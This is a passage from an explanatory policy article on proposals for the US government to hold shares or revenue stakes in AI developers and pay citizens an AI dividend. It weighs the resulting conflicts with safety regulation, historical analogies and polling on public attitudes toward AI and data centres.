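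Supporters can also defend a small dividend as insurance. If AI replaced a large part of the workforce, businesses would pay developers some of the money they now spend on wages, and the dividend would grow just as people needed it more. But competition might keep AI so cheap that wages fell by far more than developers' revenue rose. The savings would then become profits for other businesses, and a charge on AI developers wouldn't reach them.

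### What happens when the government profits from companies it regulates?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, fears how the government would use AI if it owned the AI companies. In a post on 5 June, quoted by Ma, he warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He imagined a central government AI that could rewrite history, watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, much like China's social credit system.

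Sacks was responding to Sanders's bill, and his warning makes more sense for a 50% stake than for the 5% that OpenAI reportedly discussed. The government also doesn't need shares to put pressure on a developer, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found in June. But a large stake would give it directors on the company's board. In a private meeting, they could push for a surveillance contract or for changes to what a chatbot tells people about an election. If an agency openly ordered the same thing, the company could challenge the order in court.

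Supporters of free markets also object to much smaller stakes. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told NOTUS that the government was continuing to "pick preferred companies". Her colleagues count roughly 20 private companies in which the administration holds shares, special "golden" shares or rights to buy shares, according to Lichtenberg. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of a competing start-up, the start-up would have reason to wonder whether favouritism played a part whenever it lost a contract.

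Owning shares may also make the government less willing to let a company fail. Lichtenberg called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Donated shares would cost the Treasury nothing at first. But once millions of households expected a yearly payment from OpenAI, a president would find it hard to let the company go bankrupt. Knowing this, lenders might offer OpenAI lower interest rates than they would offer a rival with a better product.

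Safety is the most serious part of this dispute. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, told NOTUS that the public shouldn't want a government that is reluctant to enforce safety rules because they could reduce "the value of its own investment". How tempted the government would be depends on what it holds. Suppose a safety order cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales for a year and a tenth of its share price.

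| The government's interest in Anthropic | What it is worth | What the safety order would cost the government | Influence as an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue | $4.05 billion a year | $405 million in cash | None |
| 5% of shares, without votes | $110 billion | $11 billion on paper | None |
| 5% of shares, with votes | $110 billion | $11 billion on paper | Little |
| 50% of shares, with votes | $1.1 trillion | $110 billion on paper | Enough to block most decisions |

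The government has much less to lose if it takes a share of revenue than if it owns stock. Trump has repeatedly boasted about the rising value of the Intel stake, so he will notice when a safety order lowers the value of a stake, even though a paper loss might not otherwise trouble a government that never planned to sell.

Non-voting shares are probably the worst choice for safety, because the government would have a large financial interest in the company's growth and no say in how it grows. A small voting stake would be nearly as bad, particularly if the government had to vote with the board, as it must at Intel.

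The government already has a milder form of this conflict with each profitable company, because it takes 21% of its taxable profits. Few voters think about corporate tax receipts when a regulator opens an investigation, but they might notice if their dividend fell from $40 to $30 after the government delayed a new model. The payment could therefore lead the public itself to oppose slowing AI down.

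Sanders thinks government ownership would make AI safer. This is a serious argument, because the government has few other clear ways to stop a release. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June only asks developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before they go on sale, and the accord that company leaders signed in September is also voluntary. Government directors with half the votes could block a release, see the results of internal safety tests, and question the staff who ran them.

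But Congress could give a regulator the same powers without buying or taking shares. A law could require developers to hand over their test results and let officials delay a dangerous model. It could also cover companies in which the government owns no shares, including foreign ones that sell their models in America. Ownership has a practical advantage mainly if Congress would agree to take shares but not to pass a safety law. That seems unlikely, since Congress has shown little interest in Sanders's bill.

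Evidence from other industries gives some support to Purser's worry. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared government-owned and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the US. The government-owned ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Some of this leniency may be because a fine on a town's water utility falls mostly on the town's residents. That reason would apply less to a company in which the public holds 5%, since a fine would fall mainly on private investors.

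Board seats may not show a government what a company is hiding. The German state of Lower Saxony holds about a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and has two seats on its supervisory board. Volkswagen still put software that cheated emissions tests into about 11 million diesel cars, and American regulators exposed it in 2015.

Norway has better managed the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. The state owns two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, but has taxed carbon emissions from offshore platforms since 1991. However, it has also kept offering companies new areas to drill. A government may be much more willing to make a company it owns operate cleanly than to make it sell less. For AI, that could mean the government sets strict testing rules but doesn't pause development, however badly the tests go.

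A revenue share wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Under a 1998 settlement, American tobacco companies make yearly payments to most states, and the payments shrink when cigarette sales fall. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a judgment, and the company said this might bankrupt it. More than thirty states asked the court to reduce the bond, partly because they relied on the payments. The same states continued to raise cigarette taxes and ban smoking in public places. Their financial interest seems to have mattered more when the company's survival was in doubt than in everyday regulation.

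If Congress wanted a dividend, it could reduce the conflict by taking a share of revenue and averaging payments over several years, so that a three-month delay to one model would barely change anyone's cheque. It could also separate the officials who collect the money from those who decide whether a model is safe. Neither step would give the government the influence that Sanders wants.

### Is it meant to buy acceptance?

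Trump said in June that people would "like it better" if they benefited from AI's success. The companies also have an interest in making AI more popular. Karp said he had been telling other executives for six months that the government would nationalise their companies, and a donation of 5% would be a cheap way to avoid losing 50%.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, reads the talks the same way. He told NOTUS that the government should not accept "tip money" but should take half of the companies' shares and distribute them to citizens, a position closer to Sanders's than to Trump's.

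A payment can be good policy even if politicians hope it will make something popular. Jay Hammond, the governor who set up Alaska's dividend, wanted residents to have a personal reason to stop legislators from raiding the oil fund, and the fund has lasted. The motive matters more if the companies or the government offer the money in place of other things people want, such as safety rules or lower electricity bills.

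Americans do seem to need persuading. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that 55% of them thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, citing a recent Quinnipiac University poll. Seven in ten opposed having a data centre near their home, according to a poll by the climate news site Heatmap that Moneywise cited the same month. People may object to almost any large building near their home, so the Heatmap result may only partly reflect views on data centres. In France, too, 62% of people surveyed in 2025 thought AI put jobs at risk, according to the French Treasury's paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).

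These polls measure how people feel about AI, not whether a cheque would change their minds. To test that usefully, pollsters would have to name an amount, because many people who like the idea of "a share of AI's success" might feel differently about $20 a year, especially after Trump's promises of $2,000 and $5,000.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, most of which would restrict construction in some way, according to a CNBC count relayed in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

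We can't infer national opinion from these results, because measures like these tend to appear in places where people are already angry about a project. But the results matter to the companies, which need land and electricity in particular towns. Majority support in a national poll won't help a developer if the county where it plans to build has just voted against the project.

A national dividend is poorly suited to changing local votes against data centres. A new data centre that added $10 a month to a family's electricity bill would cost the family $120 a year. A 5% revenue share would pay a family of four about $80, even if it voted to keep the data centre out. A community dividend would at least depend on the project going ahead, but Trump's remarks in September included no offer that residents could weigh against their bills.

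Shares held by the government might persuade even fewer people. Scott Stanford, in an opinion article for The Information, supports a dividend but complains that under the current proposals the government would keep the shares, with no explanation of how a citizen would "ever see a dollar" from them. Sanders's bill does allow direct payments, so Stanford overstates this slightly, but no household has received a cheque from the government's Intel stake.

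Sacks thinks the companies caused the distrust by advertising AI's dangers for years without explaining how it would help people. Altman's description is less gloomy. He says people can enjoy using AI and still have "anxiety about what it's going to do for the future". A yearly payment might ease that anxiety a little, but it wouldn't resolve parents' uncertainty about whether their children will find jobs after college.
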